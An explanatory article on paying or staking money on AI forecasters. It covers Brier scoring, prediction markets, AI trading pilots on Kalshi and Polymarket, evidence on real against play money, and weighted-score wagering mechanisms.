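# Making AI Forecasters Stake Money: How to Design the Incentives and How They Fail

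## How stakes are supposed to make forecasts honest

An AI forecaster is a system, usually built around a large language model, that assigns a probability to a future event. When it only states the probability, nobody connected with it loses money if it is wrong. A staked forecast is backed by capital, which grows if the forecast does well and shrinks if it does badly. Advocates of betting and prediction markets have long argued that people forecast more carefully and candidly when they have money at stake. In 2026 researchers and companies began having AI systems stake money on a large scale, mostly by giving them trading accounts on public exchanges.

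One of those accounts held $200, which Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, gave to Google's Gemini 3 to trade with for 26 days on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events. One contract asked whether the President would sign any executive order between 19 and 25 April. When the agent first looked, a contract paying $1 for "yes" cost 77 cents, and the model also put the probability at about 77%. On 22 April the model cut its probability to 31%. Much of that week's news was about an order on treatments for mental illness, but the President had signed it on 18 April, a day before the window opened. The agent bought 35 contracts at 37 cents each that would pay $1 if the President signed no order in the window. He signed none, and the agent, which had sold some contracts early, made $19.23 on an outlay that never exceeded $15.21.

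A trade association might want to plan its week around that 31%. Gemini 3, with the software around it, is the *forecaster*, the AI system that states a probability or places a bet. The research team is the *operator*, which runs the forecaster and owns the capital. The association is the *sponsor*, the party that wants the forecast and, if it runs its own scheme, sets the payment rule. The *stake* is the capital that the forecaster or its operator loses, in whole or part, if the forecast does badly. Here it was 37 cents a contract. *Settlement* is the official decision on what happened, which determines who gets the money.

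The language model owns nothing, so the operator bears any loss. The stake can affect the forecast only through what the operator does with the model, or through what the model does when its instructions and account balance show that money is at risk.

### From wagers between people to AI accounts

Stakes, or "skin in the game", are commonly used to test whether people mean what they say. Hanania argues in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige Signals to Fulfill Their Mission* that pundits now make fewer wild predictions because anyone can ask them why they do not bet. A more ambitious claim is that betting can pool what many people know. The magazine Asterisk (2026) traces this claim to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered knowledge better than any central planner, and to the economist Robin Hanson. In 2000 Hanson proposed "futarchy", a system that would use markets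 to judge whether policies deliver what they promise. Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement in favour of prediction markets in 2007, and Google, Microsoft and the CIA tried small internal markets.

Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, now handle billions of dollars a month. Asterisk reports that sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, so a sponsor with a question about disease or regulation cannot count on finding a busy market for it there.

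AI agents traded on these exchanges in 2026. From January to March, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, let six leading models trade on their own with $10,000 of real money each. All six lost money on Kalshi, between 16% and 31%. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes another agent, Raven-Agent, with a live Polymarket account. Some later results were better. By September, FutureSearch, a forecasting startup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and a developer at another startup, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These successes are not a representative sample, since people whose agents lost money have less reason to talk to journalists.

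Ordinary investors have access too. Customers of the brokerage app Public can now describe a strategy, approve the fixed rules that an AI agent derives from it, and have the agent trade Kalshi contracts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other founder, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate exchanges like Kalshi (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Veselovsky sells AI forecasts and so has an interest in saying this, but contest results make the prediction plausible. In a summer 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

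### The Brier score

A sponsor does not need an exchange. The association could ask the forecaster for a number and pay according to how close the number comes to the truth. The best-known formula for this comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a way to grade weather forecasts, something meteorologists had argued about for half a century. Let *r* be the reported probability and *x* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap between them, (*r* − *x*)², and lower is better. As a payment in dollars it becomes:

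payment = 1 − (*r* − *x*)²

Take a forecaster that believes the event has a 70% chance. The table gives what it earns from four possible reports.

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment at a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 0.7 | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 0.9 | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 1.0 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

The forecaster's expected payment is highest when it reports its true belief, whatever that belief is. If it believes *p* and reports *r*, its expected payment is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)². The middle term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster controls only the last term, the squared distance between its belief and its report, which is zero when the two are equal. A formula that gives the highest expected score for stating one's true belief is called a *proper scoring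 rule*.

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the sponsor paid 1 − |*r* − *x*|, using the plain gap instead of its square, an honest report of 0.7 would earn 58 cents on average and a report of 1.0 would earn 70. The forecaster would earn the most on average by reporting 1.0 for anything it thought more likely than not.

The Brier payment alone never makes the forecaster lose money. The sponsor can make losses possible by charging for entry, because subtracting a fixed sum does not change which report earns the most on average. With an entry charge of 75 cents, a forecaster that always answers 0.5 breaks even. One that reports 0.7 gains 16 cents if the event happens and loses 24 cents if it does not, for an average gain of 4 cents if its belief is right. The penalty for misreporting is also small. A report five percentage points away from the forecaster's belief costs it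 a quarter of a cent on average. Multiplying every payment by 1,000 would raise that penalty to $2.50.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, even when the belief is badly wrong. This limit matters for language models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often poorly calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely do not happen about 70% of the time. The survey also covers evidence that small changes to the input can change the forecast. If rewording a question shifts a model's answer from 0.6 to 0.75, it is unclear which number is the honest report.

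### What a market price means

In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and nobody has to state a probability. A trader who thinks the event has probability *p* and can buy at price *q* expects to make *p* − *q* on each contract. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so the price tends to settle where traders no longer expect to gain by doing either. This is why people read a price of 66 cents as a probability of 66%.

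The executive-order bet shows how an informed trader profits by buying before others reach the same conclusion. The agent put the probability of "yes" at 31%, so it valued a "no" contract at 69 cents. It could buy one for 37 cents, an expected gain of 32 cents. Two days later the same contract cost 68 cents, and by 27 April it cost 99. The agent's own order of about $13 will have done little to raise the price, which rose as days passed without a new executive order and other traders came to agree with the agent.

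Prediction markets are zero-sum, as Hanania points out, because one trader's gain is another's loss. After fees they are negative-sum, and the $200 pilot paid $26.31 in fees in under a month. An informed trader therefore needs less informed people to trade against, and markets with little trading have few of them. During the pandemic, Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid numbers that averaged $8,000 each. In one of them, according to Asterisk, traders put the chance of high German case numbers at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and the numbers did turn out to be high. Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, so a single miss proves little, but with so little money in the market, an expert had little to gain by correcting the price.

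Most large exchanges form their prices from an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. An order book has two prices, one for buyers and a lower one for sellers, and a forecaster whose probability falls between them has no reason to trade. Other markets use an automated market maker, a program that quotes prices from a formula such as the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

A trade also reveals less than a stated probability. Any forecaster that put the chance of an executive order below 63% would have expected to profit from buying "no" at 37 cents. A sponsor who saw only the purchase could not tell whether the forecast was 31% or 60%.

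### Four jobs for a stake

The Brier calculation is about honesty, but people who recommend stakes usually hope for more. A stake can motivate honesty and effort, signal confidence, keep out the unskilled, and move capital and influence towards those who have been right. A scheme can achieve one of these aims and fail at another, so a sponsor should know which it is paying for.

The Brier formula can be used to calculate how much research is worth to a forecaster. Suppose some research would move a forecaster's estimate from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3. Its expected payment rises from 75 cents to 79, so the research is worth 4 cents, or $4 if the sponsor multiplies all payments by 100. FutureSearch charges a few dollars for a forecast, according to Hindustan Times. The extra $4 would therefore barely cover one run of a commercial system, and an operator with higher costs would do better to skip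 the research and answer 0.5. Larger payments give the operator a reason to buy better data, test several models and drop the ones that do badly, even if the models themselves don't care about money.

A stake signals confidence when the forecaster chooses its size and a large one would be a bad bet for anyone less sure. But the size reflects how far the forecaster disagrees with the price, so a forecaster that is 95% sure of an event priced at 95 cents has nothing to gain by betting on it. Gemini 3 had no reason to trade the executive-order contract while it agreed with the market, however well founded its view was. In some systems, the model does not choose the amount. *Beyond Forecasting* explains that separate software in Raven-Agent picks the trades and sets their size, and the language model cannot override it. The size of such a bet depends on the software's rules as well as the forecast.

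Keeping out unskilled forecasters would improve combined forecasts considerably. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of the best ten bots finished almost level with them. A stake should discourage operators who expect to lose, but many people who are likely to lose evidently don't expect to. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorts traders in Kalshi's election markets by how often they traded. Those with between two and ten trades made up 57% of users and lost 9.6% of the money they traded. Those with a single trade lost 55.9%. A high minimum stake would be a stricter filter, but it would also select for wealth. A $1,000 minimum would have turned away the Preseen developer who started with $35.

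Shifting capital works more slowly and does not require anyone to judge their own ability. If two forecasters start with $100 each, and one gains 5% a month while the other loses 5%, the first holds 77% of their combined money after a year. Its bets can then move prices more, without anyone having to decide which forecaster is better. Kalshi's election markets show a similar pattern. Traders with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users but 78.7% of volume, and were the only group to profit, by 1.5%. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* concludes that the trades that moved prices most came from the traders who were most accurate on average. The figures do not show how those traders got their capital, and some may have started out rich. Luck also shifts capital, and over a few months it is hard to tell apart from skill.

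### What the honesty result assumes

The claim that honesty pays best rests on five conditions. The forecaster, or the operator acting through it, must be risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average payment. It must also bear its losses in full, be unable to influence the event, and have no outside interest in what the sponsor believes. Finally, settlement must be reliable.

An operator stops being risk neutral whenever the stake is large enough to hurt. At a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns either 91 cents or 51, while a report of 0.5 earns 75 cents for certain. A cautious operator may accept a slightly lower average in exchange for a smaller spread. If it values money by its square root, a common way to model caution, and has no other wealth, its best report is about 0.65. An operator that enjoys risk, or needs one spectacular result to attract investors, will report too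 high. For markets, Gu and colleagues prove that a forecaster more accurate than the price can make a positive *expected* profit if the market is liquid enough, but they leave risk for later work. Small stakes reduce the distortion, but they also weaken the motive for effort.

Full exposure to loss depends partly on whose money is at stake. Public's customers trade with their own savings, so a bad strategy loses money for the customer who approved it, not the company that built the agent. If an operator keeps the gains but others bear the losses beyond some point (limited liability), exaggeration can become profitable again. The condition about influence rules out a forecaster that can help bring about the event it has bet on.

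Sponsors can easily underestimate the effect of outside interests, because the incentive to report honestly is so weak. Suppose the sponsor has multiplied the Brier payments by 100. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 earns $4 less on average by reporting 0.9 than by reporting 0.7. If its operator also holds shares that would gain more than $4 in value once the sponsor acts on the higher number, the operator profits from the false report. The sponsor can raise the payments, but it rarely knows what else the operator owns.

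Settlement can fail because the question is vague. Gu and colleagues excluded a Kalshi contract on whether a version of Anthropic's Claude would be the "top-ranked AI model" on 30 April, because the rule did not name a ranking and published rankings can disagree. Settlement can also fail because somebody tampers with the measurement. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies such tampering in Polymarket's short-term cryptocurrency contracts, which drew $30–40 million a day by March 2026.

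Even a clear and honest settlement pays for predicting the official measurement, which may differ from what the sponsor wants to know. The most lucrative trade that Gu and colleagues describe from their pilot depended on this difference. The contract asked whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would stand above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The reserve had held steady at 415.44 million, but the government had announced a drawdown of 172 million, and "yes" had fallen to 12 cents. Gemini 3 worked out that the official report counts the oil as of 7 a.m. on Friday, and that the government had awarded the first drawdown contracts only that day. The agent bought 81 "yes" contracts and sold them a day later at 87 cents, for a profit of $60.75. A sponsor would have been wrong to take the purchase as a sign that the drawdown had been cancelled.

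## Whether money at risk makes forecasts more accurate

A sponsor can reward accuracy without asking anyone to risk money. It can publish a table of Brier scores, pay a bonus for the best scores, or give forecasters play money to trade with. A stake is harder to administer than any of these and turns some forecasters away, so it is worth requiring only if it improves the forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from people, who may respond to losses differently from language models.

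### Real money against play money

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two websites where people traded contracts on American football games. TradeSports customers used their own money. NewsFutures gave its members play money, gave more to anyone who ran low, and let the richest bid each month for a few real prizes. For 208 games in autumn 2003, the researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day.

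The real-money favourites had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of their games, while the play-money favourites had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8%. A close match between average price and win rate proves little on its own. Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a market that gave every team a 50% chance would match too, and would be useless. The size of the errors is more informative. The average probability given to the losing team was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money, a difference that chance easily explains. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human contestants. After 14 weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th.

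Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives the most influence to the people with the most to bet, who may have inherited their money or earned it through skills unrelated to forecasting. On NewsFutures the only way to become rich was to predict well, and some members had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

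Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had a commercial interest in this result. Football is also an easy case for play money, because journalists and bookmakers had already studied every team and the play-money traders could use that work for free, including odds shaped by other people's real-money bets. Traders would have no such free information about a regulator's next decision. There may also have been little accuracy left to gain. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) covers football, baseball and films, and finds that very simple methods perform about as well as mature markets.

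It is still unclear whether real money improves accuracy on today's much larger exchanges. In a comment that Econlib (2017) reproduced, Servan-Schreiber wrote that very little data supported the belief that real money makes forecasts more accurate. Nine years later, Asterisk tried to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with play-money and unpaid forecasting sites, but found too few questions in common. The head of FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company that competes in some sense with the exchanges, wrote the article, but the exchanges haven't published a comparison that answers the question either.

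### Markets against scored polls

A sponsor could also ask people for probabilities and score their answers instead of having them trade. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others compared the two methods in a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. The questions covered 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts, but team polls beat the market when the researchers combined the answers more carefully.

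The team gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. People who each know only part of the evidence tend to give cautious answers, which leaves their average too close to 50%, so the team also recalibrated the result with a formula that moved it away from 50%. With the setting the team later used for its larger crowd, the formula raised an average of 70% to 78%.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, made the comparison again, using 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season. They separated out elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The table gives the Brier scores. For a yes-or-no question, these are twice (*r* − *x*)², so they run from 0 to 2, and lower is still better.

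| | Larger crowd (over 400 people in each system) | Elite forecasters (122 in the market, 139 in the polls) |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Using elite forecasters cut the error by 21%. The difference between polls and markets was smaller and could be due to chance (p = .13). Even a plain average of the elite forecasters' answers beat the fully weighted poll of the larger crowd. Many elite forecasters chose their system or stayed in the one they knew, so the comparison between those in polls and those in markets is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give.

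None of these people could lose money. The market used play money, active participants received a gift certificate for taking part, and the best appeared on a leaderboard. The experiments therefore compare two ways of collecting forecasts, but do not show whether a stake would have made either more accurate. They do set a benchmark for a staked scheme to beat, which is a scored poll of forecasters with good records. A sponsor of AI forecasters can run such a poll easily, because it can put every question to every system without waiting for volunteers.

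### Who makes a real-money market accurate

Real-money markets sometimes beat professionals who have no stake. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* (Gómez-Cram) compares predictions of whether companies would beat earnings forecasts. A day before the announcements, Polymarket prices correctly predicted about 78% of outcomes, and Wall Street analysts about 62%. But the stakes were not the only difference. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that analysts update their forecasts infrequently and have conflicts of interest, so the market's fresher information could explain much of the gap.

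In a separate study, Gomez-Cram and three co-authors analysed 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025 to find where the accuracy comes from. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits, and these accounts were responsible for most of the movement in prices towards the eventual outcome. The majority of accounts generated most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate, and their losses went to the skilled minority.

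LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* describes how researchers identified skilled traders. For each account with at least ten trades, they compared the directions of its trades with random ones, and they classed the account as skilled if chance could not explain its gains. Skilled traders made up 3.1% of accounts. Market makers, who post standing offers for others to accept, made up another 0.1%. Together, the two groups took more than 30% of the profits.

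If the test wrongly passed one unskilled account in 40, luck alone would produce a group almost as large as the 3% classified as skilled. Better evidence comes from data the researchers had not used to classify the accounts, where 44% of the skilled traders qualified as skilled again. Far fewer should have done so if they had only been lucky. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), who also studied Polymarket, are more doubtful. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, they found that monthly performance persists only modestly and that the persistence may come from how the sample was selected.

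Most Polymarket users have little at risk. Pew Research Center (2026) tracked 11,989 accounts for six weeks and found that a typical user made 46 trades, with an average trade worth $6.50. Even with money at risk, people still make bets that usually lose. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that purchases at less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. The 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying these longshots made 26.6% of the next month's low-priced purchases. However, the result depends on the method. When related contracts were grouped by event, longshots gained 4.1 cents per dollar.

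If Gomez-Cram is right, a real-money market is accurate because it attracts a few skilled people and lets them take money from everyone else. If a sponsor invites six competent AI forecasters to bet against one another, there may be no steady losers in the group, so the sponsor cannot rely on losses to fund the winnings and would have to supply the money itself. It could also use a scored trial to find the most accurate systems and pay them directly.

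### How a loss reaches an AI forecaster

A language model owns nothing, so a loss can affect its forecasts only if the operator changes the system, training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or the prompt mentions the loss.

Losses, like larger payments, give an operator of AI forecasters a reason to test them and drop the bad ones. Testing may show that an expensive component doesn't improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite a study that removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. An operator that pays for computing and bears the trading losses has two reasons to run that test.

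An operator can make the same decisions from a record of scores. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who qualified as elite by play-money earnings later forecast about as well as those who qualified by Brier score. Among ordinary participants, rankings by earnings were less stable from season to season, as the researchers had expected, because one large bet can dominate a trader's results. An operator should therefore score every forecast, even if its income depends on trading. A stake is most useful when the sponsor cannot see how the operator chooses its systems and needs some assurance that the operator will drop the bad ones.

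**The training reward.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards. Suppose it makes four forecasts for an event that did happen: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Under the payment rule 1 − (*r* − *x*)², these earn 0.64, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, with an average of 0.845. Training then makes the reasoning behind the two higher forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the two lower ones less likely.

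When a model is trained on a single settled question, the update favours the most extreme forecast on the side of the outcome. An honest forecast scores best only on average over many questions, so training on a proper score needs a large and varied set of settled questions. Otherwise, the model will learn from the luck of a few outcomes.

When every trade is the same size, rewarding a model for trading profit teaches it which side of the market price to be on, but not how confident to be. If the price is 60 cents and the model buys one contract whenever its forecast is above 0.60, forecasts of 0.65 and 0.95 lead to the same trade and earn the same reward. If the model can choose how many contracts to buy, its confidence affects the reward, but so does the way it sizes its bets. Training can make a model more accurate while its trades still lose money.

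A loss has no special effect in this process. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. Subtracting the 75-cent entry charge from all four rewards above turns the worst into a loss of 11 cents, but the gaps between them stay the same, and so does the update. The rewards don't have to be money either, since the operator can calculate them from past questions without placing a bet. But the operator must make sure that the model could not already know the answers, or a proper score would reward it for remembering them. Xu and colleagues warn that a model's original training data may have included the outcomes, or that the model may receive information that was not available on the date of the forecast.

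The simplest approach is to tell the model in its prompt that it has a bankroll and show it the balance. The model's weights stay the same, and the money can be imaginary. This can improve the forecasts only if text about money changes how the model reasons or the confidence it reports.

### A betting pilot with imaginary coins

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested the prompt on its own. Six language models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the questions and a short description of each answering model, but not its name. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each of the first three rounds the predictors learned which answers had been correct.

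In the control runs, the predictors answered only yes or no. In the betting runs, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 LLMCoin, an invented currency, on each prediction, from a starting balance of 1,000,000. They won the amount staked if they were right and lost it if they were wrong. Their total stake in a round could not exceed their balance. Each predictor completed three runs under each condition, for a total of 5,400 predictions per condition.

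The betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and the control runs 79.1%. If the coins had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time (p = .089). Between the first round and the last, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points in the betting runs and 2.9 in the control runs (p = .011). Accuracy also rose with the size of the bet.

| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
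|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The betting runs had coins at risk from the first round, but they began at 75.3%, behind the control runs at 79.4%. If the coins had motivated the models to think harder, the betting runs should have done better from the start. They led only after they had seen some results, and finished at 87.2% against 82.3%. They improved by 9 points more than the control runs, but nearly half of that difference comes from their lower starting point.

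A simple rule could account for much of the learning. Four of the answering models were right on at least 90 of the 100 questions, and the other two on 22 and 38. Always predicting that the four strong models would be right and the two weak ones wrong would have been correct 86.2% of the time, more often than either condition was overall. The betting runs moved towards this rule. Their predictions had the two weak models being right about 30% of the time, compared with about 48% in the control runs. Two Mistral runs and one Qwen run also had the same accuracy as one another in each of the last three rounds, as they would if all three had settled on the same rule. If so, the nine betting runs were not independent tests, and the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

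Besides the coins, the prompts differed in how they described the models. Todasco told the control models that they were careful forecasters and the betting models that they were expert gamblers who hoped to earn a lot. Either description could have changed the results. Todasco suggests that models may respond more to a drop in their balance than to the word "wrong", but no predictor finished any round with fewer coins than it had at the start. The pilot therefore cannot show how a model behaves when it is losing, which matters because some models chase their losses.

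Only two of the 170 largest bets were wrong. The models already had some sense of which predictions were safe, and betting let them express it in a way that yes-or-no answers did not. A sponsor could therefore accept the predictions with large stakes and send the rest to a person for checking. The pilot supports stakes as a signal of confidence more than as a motive to forecast accurately.

Part of the pattern in the table may come from timing, because large bets were easier to make in the later rounds, when accuracy was higher anyway. In the first round, a predictor could stake an average of at most 6,667 coins on each of its 150 predictions. By the last round, the average balance was 4.3 million coins, enough to stake about 28,700 on each prediction. Timing could explain a good part of the rise in accuracy from 76% to 89%, but it cannot explain the 98.8% on the largest bets, since overall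 accuracy in the last round was only 87.2%.

The signal also depended on the models not following their instructions too closely. Todasco told them to maximise their coins. A predictor that maximised only its expected balance would have put about 100,000 coins on each of its ten safest predictions in the first round and a single coin on almost all the others. Its stakes would have given almost no information about those other 140 predictions. One Qwen run instead staked one coin on every prediction in the first round.

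The control models never gave a probability, so the pilot cannot show whether a stake reveals more about a model's confidence than asking for a probability would. A better test would ask both groups for a probability, give them the same role and feedback, and show a balance to only one group. Until such a test shows that the balance helps, a sponsor that only wants to know how confident a model is should ask for a probability and score it.

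### What stakes cost

A stake ties up money until the question settles. Suppose a contract costs *q*, the forecaster thinks it has probability *p* of paying $1, and the question settles in *T* years. At a safe interest rate *i*, the operator's money would instead grow to *q*(1 + *i*)^*T*, so the bet is worth making only if *p* is greater than that. The table applies this rule at an interest rate of 5%, ignoring fees and assuming that the exchange pays no interest on money held in bets.

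| Time to settlement | Lowest probability at which a 50-cent contract is worth buying | Price at which an impossible event can stay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50.6% | 1.2 cents |
| 1 year | 52.5% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 years | 57.9% | 13.6 cents |
| 5 years | 63.8% | 21.6 cents |

The last column shows how wrong a price can be without anyone having a reason to correct it. Suppose an event cannot happen, but the contract that pays if it does costs 12 cents. A forecaster that knows this can buy the opposite contract for 88 cents and is certain to receive $1. If the question settles in three years, the trade returns 13.6% in total. The safe investment returns 15.8% over the same period, so the forecaster earns more by leaving the price uncorrected.

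Small disagreements with the market price also go unreported. A forecaster that thinks an event is 55% likely will not bet at 50 cents on a three-year question, because the interest lost on the stake outweighs the expected profit. The sponsor therefore never learns its estimate. AI makes the research cheaper but does not reduce the lost interest. Paying forecasters by Brier score, with no entry charge, avoids the problem because it ties up none of the operator's money.

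There is some evidence that markets do worse on long questions. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, polls had their biggest advantage over markets at the beginning of long questions. The traders used play money, so they weren't giving up interest, but their supply was limited and they may have preferred to use it on questions that would settle sooner. Asterisk found that more trading went with significantly better accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of its sample. This is a correlation, and the busier long markets may have covered easier questions. A sponsor that wants stakes on long questions should at least pay interest on those stakes.

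Stakes also give less influence to forecasters with little money. Suppose a small operator has $100 and a very good system that puts an event at 80%, while a large operator has $10,000 and a mediocre system that puts it at 50%. The average weighted by capital is 50.3%, so the better forecast barely changes the result. The small operator can gain influence if it keeps winning, but the sponsor may need the answer long before then. A poll that weights forecasters by their past scores would give the better system more influence as soon as it had a record.

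Using real money also creates legal and practical problems. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues list regulation, security and the duty to look after other people's deposits, and note that a company could hardly make its employees risk their own savings to improve its forecasts. A company can more easily require a stake from an AI supplier, but the supplier will add the cost of the capital and the risk to its price. The sponsor could instead lend every forecaster the same stake, which would let poor but skilled operators take part. But the sponsor would then bear the losses, so operators would have much less reason to avoid them.

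## Paying for stated probabilities in proportion to the stake

A wagering mechanism pays forecasters from one another's stakes, whereas a sponsor that pays by Brier score has to fund every payment itself. The mechanism collects a probability and a stake from each forecaster and, after the question settles, moves money from those with worse scores to those with better ones. Unlike a market, it gives the sponsor every forecaster's probability, even when they all agree.

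### The weighted-score rule

Most later designs build on a rule that Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed in 2008 and named weighted-score wagering:

payout = stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score)

The average covers all the forecasters, including the one receiving the payout. The payout is a net gain or loss, which is added to or subtracted from the forecaster's returned stake. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so no forecaster can lose more than its stake.

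Suppose three AI forecasters bet on whether a regulator will approve a drug this year. Each forecaster's score is 1 − (*r* − *x*)², the Brier payment used earlier.

| | A | B | C | Stake-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $10 | $10 | $20 | |
| Report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Score if approved | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| **Payout if approved** | **+$1.35** | **+$0.15** | **−$1.50** | |
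| Score if not approved | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| **Payout if not approved** | **−$2.65** | **+$0.15** | **+$2.50** | |

C put up half the money, so its score gets half the weight in the average. If the regulator approves the drug, A's score is 0.135 above the average, and A earns 0.135 times its $10 stake, or $1.35. The payouts always sum to zero because they amount to transfers between pairs of forecasters. Each transfer is the difference between the two scores, multiplied by both stakes and divided by the total staked. After an approval, C pays A $1.05 and B 45 cents, and B pays A 30 cents.

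Based on their own beliefs, forecaster A expects to profit by 55 cents, B by 15 and C by 50. These expectations cannot all be right, since one forecaster's gain is another's loss. The forecasters are willing to bet only because none of them revises its belief when the others disagree.

The payments are small compared with the stakes. A's worst loss is $2.65 on a stake of $10. A could lose nearly all of its stake only if it reported 0 or 1, was wrong, and faced much larger stakes on the opposite extreme. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) object in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* that a stake hardly works as a budget when so little of it is at risk. Tying up A's $10 for a year would also cost it 50 cents in interest at 5%, nearly all of its expected gain.

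### The properties designers want

The table lists five properties that a sponsor would want and shows whether the weighted-score rule has them.

| Property | Meaning | Weighted-score rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A forecaster expects to earn most by reporting its true belief | Yes, if forecasters would not learn from one another |
| Voluntary participation | An honest forecaster does not expect to lose by taking part | Yes, judged by its own belief |
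| Budget balance | The sponsor never has to add money | Yes, the payouts sum to zero |
| No gain from splitting | Dividing a stake among several accounts does not raise the total payout | Yes |
| No arbitrage | No forecaster can secure a gain whatever happens | No |

The rule still rewards honesty even though a forecaster's own score raises the average that is subtracted from it. A holds a quarter of the money, so when its score rises by 0.01, the average rises by only 0.0025. A therefore still earns more from a higher score, which makes an honest report its best choice.

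Protection against splitting matters especially with AI forecasters, because an operator can easily run the same model under several names. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe an older rule by Kilgour and Gerchak that pays each forecaster its own score minus the plain average of the others' scores. Suppose an operator's score is 0.1 above that of two equally good rivals. With one account it earns 0.1. With two accounts making the same report, each account beats the average of the other three accounts by 0.067, so the operator earns 0.133. Under the weighted-score rule, A would earn 67.5 cents on each of two $5 accounts, for the same total of $1.35 as before.

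Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, studied rules that redistribute exactly the money staked, with payouts that vary smoothly with the reports. They required the rule to treat all forecasters alike, reward reports closer to the true probability, ignore whether a forecaster splits a stake across accounts, and take stakes into account only as shares of the total. They proved that only the Brier version of the weighted-score rule meets all these conditions, apart from versions that scale down every gain and loss by the same factor. These rules allow arbitrage, so a sponsor that wants to eliminate it has to drop at least one of the conditions.

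### A sure gain for the forecaster in the middle

B earns 15 cents whether or not the regulator approves the drug. The other two reports have a stake-weighted average of 0.6, and their average score is 0.82 after an approval and 0.62 otherwise. A report of 0.6 scores 0.84 or 0.64, which is 0.02 better either way. The Brier score penalises large errors disproportionately, so a report at the average of differing reports always scores better than those reports do on average. Any report between about 0.58 and 0.61 would have guaranteed B a gain.

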